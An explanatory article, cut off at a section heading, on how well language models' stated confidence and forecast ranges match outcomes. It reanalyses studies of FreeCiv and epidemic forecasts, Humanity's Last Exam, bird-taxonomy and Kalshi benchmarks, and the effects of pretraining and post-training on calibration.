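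Epstein and colleagues also suggest that reasoning itself may make ranges too narrow, because a model that commits to one line of thought stops considering answers that other lines would have produced. If so, more reasoning should produce narrower ranges, but *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found wider ranges at higher reasoning effort. Truncation also doesn't easily explain the misses in *CausalDS*, where the models usually calculated their intervals with code.

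## Can more capable models widen their ranges and still forecast worse?

More capable models can widen their ranges and still forecast worse, at least when the measure is an average score. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied forecasts of quantities that grow quickly and may then collapse. More capable models gave wider ranges, and the share of outcomes below their 90th percentiles was closer to 90%, but their average CRPS (the Brier score added up over every threshold) was worse. A few enormous overshoots probably explain much of this. The same research group later found that more capable models forecast better, but mostly on quantities that can't fall.

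### Forecasting an invented world

Merrill and colleagues ranked up to 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks into one number. Their main test, FBSim, uses FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game about competing civilizations. Computer players play to turn 60, and the model reads a report on each civilization's money, land, population and history. It then forecasts the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a later value, such as the number of cities at turn 240. The game then continues until the actual value is known. Every game is new, so no model can have memorized the outcome.

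The questions are about outcomes 30 to 210 turns ahead, in steps of 30. At each step, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between capability and CRPS performance, which would be +1 if more capable models always scored better and −1 if they always scored worse. The correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210.

Researchers call a decline in performance with scale "inverse scaling". *Inverse Scaling* (2023) documented it on 11 datasets collected through a public contest. But *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that performance on some of those tasks recovered in still larger models.

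In FBSim, the reversal depended on the quantity being forecast. Treasuries, territory, population and city counts often fall during a game, and treasuries lost more than 40% of their peak value in 91% of cases. All four had negative correlations at 210 turns, from −0.46 for treasuries to −0.10 for city counts. The correlation was +0.22 for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and +0.12 for a civilization's overall score. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own.

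More capable models' relative performance fell mostly at the top of the range. For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and pinball loss performance at the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns. At the 10th percentile, the correlation changed little.

### One epidemic curve

Merrill and colleagues propose that more capable models recognize fast growth and extrapolate it further, which raises the top of their ranges. They tested this with 50 simulated epidemics. Each model saw 60 days of case counts, without being told what the numbers represented, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

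In one such epidemic, with values we took from the middle of the published settings, five people in a population of 500,000 catch a disease on day 20. Each infected person at first infects 2.75 others. By day 60 there are about 16,000 new infections a day, nearly four times as many as a week earlier. By day 90 there are about 1,000 a day, because most people have already had the disease. If infections had kept growing at the day-60 pace, there would be about 5 million a day by then, ten times the whole population.

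Suppose a cautious forecaster puts the 90th percentile for day 90 at 50,000 and a bolder one puts it at 5 million. When the outcome falls below the 90th percentile forecast, the pinball loss is a tenth of the gap between them, so an outcome of 1,000 gives the cautious forecaster a loss of 4,900 and the bolder one a loss of about 500,000. If growth had continued to 5 million, as it could in a larger country, the bolder forecaster would have lost nothing and the cautious one about 4.5 million. The bolder forecast is better on average if growth has more than a 10% chance of continuing to that level, so a single overshoot doesn't show that it was a mistake.

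The paper attributes the fall in cases to a public-health intervention that reduces transmission. But in this example new infections peak around day 66, before the earliest possible intervention on day 70. In many of the simulated epidemics, the disease would have run out of people to infect.

### Is it the growth or the crash?

On the simulated epidemics, the correlation between capability and CRPS performance was −0.62. It was +0.61 on synthetic series that grew in a straight line before a similar crash, and +0.70 when the drop in those series was permanent. Crashes alone therefore do not seem to make more capable models forecast worse.

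(The paper contradicts itself about this comparison. The main text and one appendix report positive correlations, but Appendix E describes the correlation as "null at all horizons", and the second version still contains both statements. Neither description implies inverse scaling, so the conclusion survives.)

A second control is missing, one with series that grow ever faster and do not crash. It would show how much the bolder forecasts gain when growth continues. We need to know this before calling those forecasts overcommitted, although Merrill and colleagues argue that the control would add little.

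Capability rankings compare models that differ in many ways, including their training data and developer. The researchers therefore also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models, each before and after post-training. The table shows their CRPS at 210 days over 100 simulated epidemics and 100 series with steady growth. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest 10% of series.

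| Model | Median CRPS, epidemics | Trimmed mean CRPS, epidemics | Median CRPS, steady growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70B, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70B, after post-training | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405B, before post-training | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405B, after post-training | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

Both size and post-training made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was far worse than either alone. Post-training raised the median forecast error (CRPS) by about a fifth in the smaller model and 34-fold in the larger one. At 16 days ahead, the four versions still had similar median forecasts.

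This is the paper's best evidence that capability itself matters, but it doesn't test stated ranges. Models without post-training follow instructions unreliably, so the researchers had all four models continue the list of numbers ten times and treated the ten continuations as the forecast. Each predicted number influences the next, so a small error in the growth rate can compound over 210 steps and produce a CRPS of 10¹⁶, even though no simulated population exceeds a million. The comparison also can't separate the effect of fast growth from that of the crash, because the steady-growth series in this experiment had no crash.

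### Measles, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. The correlation was −0.54 for Covid-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for house prices in 19 American cities after 2005, and −0.59 for consumer prices in 12 periods of hyperinflation. They chose all three datasets because the trend had broken. This selection penalizes any forecaster who gave continued growth a reasonable chance, because it leaves out the cases where growth did continue.

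They therefore give more weight to measles. The data cover 1,339 state-seasons in the United States between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine, where a state-season is one state's case counts from one summer to the next. The models saw 12 weeks of rising cases and forecast at least 18 weeks ahead. The correlation was +0.64 at two weeks ahead, crossed zero at about eight, and reached −0.41 at 20.

Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 for recent American seasons and +0.22 for severe historical ones, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers had expected this because cases rise less steeply in flu seasons than in measles outbreaks. But the historical test included only seven models, so it could easily have missed an effect.

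In most of these tests, the prompt contained only numbers. When it also named the country and start date of the Covid-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, a sentence identifying the numbers as cases of a communicable disease raised the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks. A health agency would normally include such information, so the results without it probably overstate the problem in practice. But naming the country had no effect on the hyperinflation forecasts, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about these periods. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian prices from the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them, but still followed the trend to a central estimate about seven million times too high.

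### Wider ranges, better coverage, lower scores

The most direct evidence on calibration is the analysis of coverage and width in Appendix E. The game figures in the table are for the four quantities that often fall.

| | Game, 210 turns ahead | Measles, 16 weeks ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes below the stated 90th percentile (should be 90%) | 61% | 21% |
| Outcomes below the stated median (should be 50%) | 44% | 10% |
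| Correlation of capability with coverage at the 90th percentile | +0.53 | +0.54 |
| Correlation of capability with range width | +0.73 | +0.45 |
| Correlation of capability with CRPS performance | −0.50 | −0.40 |

On average the 90th percentiles were much too low, especially for measles. More capable models set them higher, which widened their ranges and improved their coverage. Their scores did not improve, although a proper score rewards moving a percentile toward its correct position.

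But coverage counts each series once, while CRPS adds up the size of every error. Suppose two models state 90th percentiles for ten outcomes:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome 50 above the 90th percentile (loss of 45) | 4 | 2 |
| Outcome 50 below it (loss of 5) | 6 | 7 |
| Outcome 10,000 below it (loss of 1,000) | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage at the 90th percentile | 60% | 80% |
| Average pinball loss | 21 | 112.5 |

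Model B has better coverage and, if the two models' 10th percentiles are the same, wider ranges on average. Its average loss is still five times as high as Model A's because of a single forecast. Without that forecast, its average loss would be 14, which is lower than Model A's.

Something similar probably happened with measles. Several models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases at 16 weeks, while three Mistral models averaged about 400. With 1,339 series, one CRPS of 134 million is enough to raise the average to 100,000. A rank correlation limits the influence of any one model's average, but a few series can still determine that average. Median scores, or scores computed on the logarithms of case counts, would show whether the more capable models were also worse on a typical series.

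Merrill and colleagues explain the three results differently. They say the higher 90th percentiles help in the rare cases where outcomes reach the upper tail, but do more harm in the common cases where outcomes stay near the median. Their coverage figures don't fit this account. Outcomes exceeded the stated 90th percentile in 39% of the game forecasts and 79% of the measles forecasts, so high outcomes were not rare. The top of the range was too low in most measles forecasts, so the overshoots must have come from the other 21%.

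According to the appendix, it was also the upper tail that moved, while the lower one stayed in place. But the distance from the 10th percentile to the median grew with capability almost as consistently as the distance from the median to the 90th, with correlations of +0.70 and +0.75 in the game. If the 10th percentile stayed in place, the median must have risen. So the more capable models' central estimates changed along with their stated uncertainty, and poorer estimates may partly explain their worse scores.

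According to the main text, capable models miscalibrate the upper tail. In the appendix, however, coverage at the 90th percentile moved closer to 90%, so calibration there improved on average. The main text's conclusion could still be right within groups of forecasts. If a model's 90th percentile is too low for most epidemics and far too high for a few, the model is badly calibrated in both groups, even if its average coverage improves. Splitting CRPS into miscalibration and resolution would help test this.

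Average coverage in the game may also hide errors in opposite directions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which describes the benchmark in more detail, reports that about half of treasury outcomes were below the stated 10th percentile at 180 and 210 turns. Treasuries were therefore often lower than the models considered likely, even though outcomes across the four quantities exceeded the 90th percentile far too often.

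### Why Brier scores from the same forecasts improve

Merrill and colleagues also converted the game forecasts into yes-or-no predictions. For each quantity and turn, they took the median outcome as a threshold, used each model's five percentiles to find the probability it gave to exceeding that threshold, and calculated a Brier score. More capable models did better on this measure (correlation +0.50) but worse on CRPS for the same forecasts (−0.51).

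The epidemic example shows how this can happen. There were 1,000 new infections on day 90, and the bolder forecaster had given at least a 10% chance of exceeding every number up to 5 million. At any one threshold above 1,000, a 10% chance gets a Brier score of only 0.1² = 0.01, which looks good. But CRPS sums these scores over about 5 million thresholds, so it comes to at least about 50,000. If the forecaster's 90th percentile had been 50,000, the same calculation would give only about 500.

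A Brier score at the median threshold barely reflects that difference, because it can never exceed 1. It improves when a forecaster recognizes that an outcome will probably be high, and many models' forecasts were too low. For measles at 16 weeks, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. More capable models had better Brier scores at every one, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55. The worse CRPS therefore seems to come mainly from thresholds above the 90th percentile, where some models still put substantial probability.

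The better Brier scores could come from better resolution, so they do not prove better calibration either. They show that a leaderboard based on yes-or-no questions can rank models higher even if they make enormous errors when forecasting quantities. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring the tails as well, using CRPS or Brier scores at several high thresholds.

### How secure is the ranking?

The reversal doesn't depend on a single company's models. Leaving out each company in turn gave correlations between −0.35 and −0.53 in the game at 210 turns, and OpenAI's ten models alone gave −0.80 for the quantities that often fall. Those ten models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and differ in much more than capability, so in their case it is hard to accept Merrill and colleagues' argument that comparisons within a company hold training methods roughly constant.

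The measles result is more fragile. Removing the three Mistral models halved the correlation at 16 weeks, from −0.40 to −0.20, and two of the three were the same model under different names.

The game result also comes from only 11 games. Each horizon had about 330 questions, covering six quantities for five civilizations per game. Outcomes within a game are linked, since one civilization's conquest is another's loss. The published 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02, but it accounts only for the choice of models. Accounting for the choice of games too would widen the interval, which might then include zero.

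### A later test with the opposite result

In November 2026 the research group published a larger study, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), under almost the same title as its benchmark paper. The group tested 24 models, many of them newer, on eight FreeCiv games. It replayed each game 1,000 times from turn 60 to compare forecasts with the distribution of possible outcomes instead of a single result.

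This time, more capable models had better CRPS. The correlation was +0.59 overall and positive at every horizon, up to 150 turns ahead. The shorter maximum horizon can't explain the change, because the correlation in the first study was already −0.36 at 150 turns.

The choice of questions might explain this result. None of the 300 questions about quantities concerned treasuries, which had shown the strongest reversal. According to the published list of question types, 240 asked about technologies or running totals that can't fall, such as the number of cities captured since turn 60. The other 60, about scores, population, cities and territory, contributed only about 11% of the average CRPS. The study therefore provides little evidence about forecasts of growth followed by collapse.

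More capable models also did better on simulated epidemics, with a correlation of +0.75. But the models had to forecast the total number of new infections over 20 or 40 days in a region of 5,000 people, and they were given the disease's parameters. That total couldn't fall and had a natural upper limit. Even so, a forecast from standard epidemic equations did better than 17 of the 24 models.

Models that performed relatively well didn't necessarily forecast well. In FreeCiv, the models' 90% intervals contained between 22% and 77% of the replayed outcomes. No model beat a simple method that added the changes seen in other games to the current value. Claude Fable, the most capable model by the index, ranked 13th of 24.

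Lee and colleagues also returned to the 1,339 measles seasons. At most a quarter of outcomes should exceed a 75th percentile, but at 20 weeks an average of 82% did across 28 models. They conclude that the models' upper percentiles were too low. This fits the coverage figures in the earlier paper's appendix better than it fits that paper's warning about overshooting in routine seasons. They describe the measles task as selected because it includes only sufficiently large outbreaks and uses the complete season to place each forecast before the peak. This selection probably makes high outcomes more common than they would be for someone forecasting a season as it unfolds.

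## Is it the same for confidence in right-or-wrong answers?

To a large extent it is. More capable models usually have smaller calibration errors on questions with right and wrong answers, but much of this improvement comes from their higher accuracy, because a model that is always confident has a smaller calibration error when it is right more often. On one hard exam, higher accuracy can account for nearly all of the difference in calibration error between the weakest and the strongest models. There is also some evidence of real improvement, mainly in how well larger models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

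For a question such as "Which element has the highest melting point?", the model gives an answer and a probability that it is correct, rather than an interval. Calibration and sharpness mean the same as they do for rain forecasts. If the model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and its confidences are sharp if they are near 0% or 100%.

### Calibration error and ranking

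The usual measure is expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. If group k holds n_k of the N answers, then

expected calibration error = Σ (n_k/N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|.

A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 if a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, and 1 if every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them would leave AUROC unchanged.

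The table shows four invented models. The last one's confidence is 100% on half the questions, of which it gets 90% right, and 80% on the other half, of which it gets 30% right.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 100% | 60% | 40 points | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Always 100% | 96% | 4 points | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Always 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.24 |
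| 100% or 80% | 60% | 30 points | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The first two models behave in the same way, and neither model's confidence helps identify its mistakes. The second has a tenth of the calibration error only because it makes a tenth of the mistakes. The third has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check. The fourth looks badly calibrated, yet its confidence is by far the most informative. Recalibrating its confidence levels to 90% and 30% would reduce its Brier score to 0.15, while no recalibration could get the third model's score below 0.24.

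### An easy test and a hard one

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, comes close to the always-confident model. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (2025), Han, Lee and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested o1 and three later OpenAI models on two sets of questions. GSM8K contains simple maths problems that these models almost always solve, and Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 very hard academic questions. The researchers used a variant of calibration error that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

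| Model | Hard exam: accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | GSM8K: accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |

o1 was nearly as confident on the hard exam as on the easy problems, but its calibration error was 83 points on one and 4 on the other. The ranking also depends on the test, since o3 had the smallest error on the hard exam and the largest on GSM8K, where it was underconfident.

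Between o1 and o3, the gap between confidence and accuracy on the hard exam narrowed by about 50 points, 12 from higher accuracy and 38 from lower confidence. Han and colleagues found little sign that the models had learned which questions they were likely to get wrong. When they replaced each model's confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100, o3's error was 36, compared with 34 for its own confidences. Its accuracy was also much the same whether its confidence was high or low. Models get most questions on this exam wrong, so lower confidence reduces the error even if a model is no less confident on the questions it gets wrong than on those it gets right.

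(The random numbers themselves did better for more accurate models. Their error was 45 with o1's answers and 36 with o3's, although they contain no knowledge of any kind.)

o3's underconfidence on GSM8K depended partly on the prompt. When the researchers also asked for an explanation of the confidence score, o3 stopped giving scores below 50% and its error fell from 24 to 9, even though it never supplied the explanation. And all the models except o4-mini and o3 stayed above 90% on both tests, so what they knew about the difficulty of the exam hardly showed in their answers.

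### The hard exam in 2026

Models have since become much better at the exam. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard scored 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50. After an update in September 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard scored 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. The table averages the updated results in three groups, leaving out two models with no calibration error listed.

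| Models | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | Sum of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 models below 10% accuracy | 6% | 80 | 86 |
| 22 models from 10% to 35% | 20% | 59 | 79 |
| 9 models above 36% | 43% | 44 | 87 |

Adding an overconfident model's accuracy to its calibration error gives a rough estimate of its average confidence, because the error is mostly the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy. For the four OpenAI models on this exam, the estimate is within 3 points of the true figure. The strongest group's error is 36 points lower than the weakest group's, and its accuracy is 37 points higher. So the strongest models seem to be about as confident as the weakest ones, and their higher accuracy can explain the whole difference in error.

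Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. The models ranked second and third both answer about 46% of questions correctly, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The second-ranked model must be stating much lower confidence, though only a measure such as AUROC would show whether its confidence is lower on the questions it gets wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article on the benchmark, lists February 2026 results for named models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 45.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 50, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% accuracy and an error of 46, so Gemini was 11 points more accurate but no better calibrated.

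The exam probably exaggerates overconfidence. Its creators accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which selects for confident mistakes, especially by models similar to those used in the selection. A 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested that about 30% of the exam's official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one counts as overconfident.

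Accuracy is now high enough here too to limit how much calibration error overconfidence can produce. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 80% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions, released in September 2026. At that accuracy, a model that gave 100% confidence for every answer would have a calibration error of 20, which matches the lowest error among the nine strongest models on the full exam.

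### Eighty models on one test

The largest comparison measured ranking as well as calibration. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its own response, asked the model to state its confidence as a number, and had a separate model judge how uncertain the response sounded from words such as "probably" and "might".

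Larger models generally did better on both expected calibration error and AUROC. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that Alibaba trained at several sizes under similar conditions. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions did better than the smaller ones on both measures, while the 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion versions were often close to random guessing. The gains levelled off, and the 8-billion version was already competitive.

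Larger models also answer more questions correctly, so part of the fall in calibration error could again come from higher accuracy. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that gives every answer the same high confidence stays at 0.5 however accurate it becomes. It is still not proof, since AUROC can also rise when the questions divide more clearly into easy and hard ones for the model.

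When a judge rated confidence from the wording of the answers, the result was partly reversed, with small models often ranking their right answers above their wrong ones better than large models did. Tao and colleagues traced this to small models that ignored the instructions. The judge rated such responses as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the small models got credit for recognising errors they had not recognised.

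Post-training improved both measures at every size of Qwen3 and with all three ways of obtaining confidence. So did reasoning mode. In the models examined most closely, reasoning reduced the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%. These results favour reasoning more than the interval studies did, where results were mixed.

Even so, a model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its uncertainty estimates. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B were among the more accurate models but had poor estimates. The largest Qwen3 model, in reasoning mode, was right 67% of the time, about 15 points less than GPT-4.1, but had some of the best estimates by all three methods. The ceiling can't explain this, because it favours GPT-4.1. If both models had always reported 100% confidence, Qwen3's calibration error would have been 33 and GPT-4.1's about 18.

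Calibration and ranking were also nearly uncorrelated across models when confidence was inferred from their wording. A leaderboard of calibration errors is therefore little help in finding the model whose confidence best identifies its mistakes.

### When flat confidence wins

The problem of the model that always gives 60% arose in a small independent benchmark from 2026. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimated how many species belong to various genera, families and orders of birds, giving a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for each. Bird taxonomy is a suitable subject because models should know it fairly well, but the counts change as specialists split and merge species.

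GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was the best-calibrated model by expected calibration error alone. Its confidence and accuracy hardly varied from question to question, and the two happened to be close. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest errors in their estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated, so more varied confidence did not guarantee better calibration.

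The ranking is weak evidence because each model answered only 54 questions. At 60% accuracy, the standard error would be nearly 7 percentage points. The benchmark's creator estimated that separating Sonnet 4.6 from Opus 4.8 would take about 1,000 questions, and separating Sonnet 5 from Opus 4.8 more than 3,000. Some answers could be checked against each other without an answer key, because a genus can't contain more species than the family it belongs to. Although the models answered each question in a separate session, only Claude Haiku 4.5 gave answers that broke this limit, and it did so twice.

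### Confidence in an answer or in the ability to answer

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Its confidence can therefore refer to one particular answer or to the share of all its possible answers that would be correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of calibration response calibration and the second capability calibration.

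Call that share μ. If a model solves a problem in 70% of attempts, a capability-calibrated confidence is 70%. For response calibration, the ideal confidence depends on the attempt: 100% if this answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. With s as the stated confidence, the squared error is (s − μ)² for capability and (s − 1)² or s² for a response. The two are linked by

average response error = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

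The last term is the variance of the model's correctness, and no confidence stated before the answer can remove it. If a model's confidence is 70% when μ is 70%, its capability error is zero but its average response error is 0.21.

So greater capability can also improve a model's score without improving its self-knowledge. Suppose a model always states a confidence 10 points above μ. If μ rises from 60% to 90%, its average response error falls from 0.25 to 0.10, but its capability error stays at 0.01 because it is as overconfident as before.

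Capability calibration can also distinguish models that score the same on the usual measures. Suppose two models assign 50% confidence to every answer and are right half the time. One always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance on each. Both have an expected calibration error of zero and an average response error of 0.25. But the first model's capability error is also 0.25, because its confidence is the same on questions it always solves and questions it never solves, while the second model's is zero. Expected calibration error misses this difference because it averages over groups of questions, which is why Yang and colleagues prefer the Brier score.

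The drawback is that the true μ can't be observed, and estimating it takes many answers. The researchers used 100 answers per question, for three small open-weight models on seven datasets. Even then, the standard error is 5 percentage points for a question the model solves half the time. The extra sampling seems justified, because single answers were a poor guide to μ. On a single attempt, one of the models, Olmo 3 7B, missed some trivia questions that it almost always answered correctly.

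### Forecasts of yes-or-no events

A model could have memorised the answers to exam questions, but not the outcomes of future events. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. All the questions were settled after October 1, 2025. Five models had accuracies between 64% and 69%, but their expected calibration errors ranged from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

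The published figures suggest a different explanation. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" answer and then for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 almost certainly gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. It answered "no" 231 times, yet gave a probability below 50% only once. If it answered "no" and added "90", meaning 90% sure of "no", the benchmark recorded a 90% forecast of "yes".

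| Model | "Yes" answers | Probability of "yes" recorded as 50% or more | Published calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 28.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 29.7 | 16.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 29.8 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 39.5 | 14.8 |

Only Claude's probabilities roughly match its answers, and only Claude has a low published error. The last column is the same under either reading of the prompt because it uses each model's confidence in the more likely side. By that measure, all five models were still overconfident, but by 4 to 16 points on average. From Nel's tables, we estimate that GPT-5.2's calibration error would be about 15 points if its numbers referred to its chosen answers. That is close to Claude's 12, so the test gives little reason to think that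 reasoning harmed calibration.

Murphy's decomposition of Claude's published results gives a reliability term of 0.020, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.241. Claude's Brier score of 0.227 was therefore only slightly better than the 0.241 of someone who always stated the overall frequency of "yes". With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that made the same forecasts would have had an expected calibration error of about 6 points by chance.

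*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) provides better evidence of real improvement. It tested models on automatically written questions about future events and split their Brier scores into calibration and refinement, which is essentially resolution. Better-performing models tended to do better on both, so their advantage in these forecasts was not only sharpness. Accuracy improves calibration less directly here than on an exam, because a yes-or-no forecast can be calibrated at 50% as easily as at 95%.

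ForecastBench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, compares models with superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. Its headline results are Brier scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20, run a year later. By July 2026 the institute had concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the remaining gap between models and superforecasters had probably closed.

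Either better calibration or better resolution could produce an improvement of 0.015 on its own. For calibration, correcting forecasts that were typically 12 percentage points too high or too low would be enough (0.12² is about 0.015).

Two features of the benchmark make it harder to tell whether a score reflects the model's own calibration. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters receive the current market price, so a model can match the market's calibration by copying the price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters with enough settled market questions scored worse than the price they were given, and that none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Some entrants also adjust the probabilities their models produce. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench with the help of statistical corrections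 for language models' biases, so its calibration comes partly from those corrections.

A newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), reports expected calibration error next to a version of the Brier score.

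## Why would training improve accuracy without improving calibration?

Different stages of language model training reward different things. The first stage, pretraining, rewards probabilities that match how often things occur, and models are usually fairly well calibrated after it. Later stages often reward only correct answers, so they can raise accuracy without correcting the confidence a model states. Neither reward depends on whether the ranges a model states contain the true value.

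### The log-loss argument

During pretraining, a model predicts each next token in a huge amount of text. The penalty for each prediction is the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.61 for 1%. The log loss is a proper score, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

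Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 70% in situations where that token comes next only 60% of the time. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the expected penalty is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, so it should soon correct such a simple error. The correction requires no extra knowledge of the subject. A weak model can be calibrated if it gives modest probabilities, and a stronger model can give higher probabilities and still be calibrated because it is right more often. On this argument, models should be well calibrated at every level of capability, and extra knowledge should mostly improve resolution.

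Early tests supported the prediction of good calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, using the probability a model gave each letter as its probability for that answer. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration usually improved with size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the pretrained GPT-4 as highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but much less so after post-training.

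Kadavath and colleagues saw similar damage in a model trained with human feedback, but largely repaired it with one adjustment. They increased the model's "temperature" to 2.5, which raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options, a probability of 95% becomes 76%. The same setting worked on three tests, which suggests that post-training had mainly made the model's probabilities too extreme without changing their order.

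### Confidence in whole answers

Outside multiple-choice tests, a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris" for the capital of France. Calibrated probabilities for single tokens don't guarantee calibrated confidence in the answer they express. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) study when token-level calibration leads to calibrated confidence in answers. They sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and use the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

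They prove that a model has this property exactly when a certain kind of adjustment can't lower its log loss. One such adjustment is to make every wording of the most common answer a little less likely whenever that answer has a 70% share. A model writes one token at a time, so to apply this rule it must estimate, before the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer, but it doesn't need to know which answer is right. They then assume, plausibly, that pretraining removes every error that is easy to learn to correct.

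The theory predicts that base models, which have only been pretrained, are calibrated when they answer immediately. It does not predict calibration after reinforcement learning, which does not minimise log loss, or when a model reasons at length, because the model often can't predict its final answer beforehand.

In more than 650 experiments on trivia and maths questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. So calibration can stay flat as capability grows because it was already good. This is very different from some written intervals, which remain just as overconfident as capability grows.

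Many post-trained models were overconfident. Higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence, and among these models, calibration error fell with accuracy by little more than that alone would cause. Reasoning could instead make models underconfident. When base models reasoned through school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

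### Which stage does the damage?

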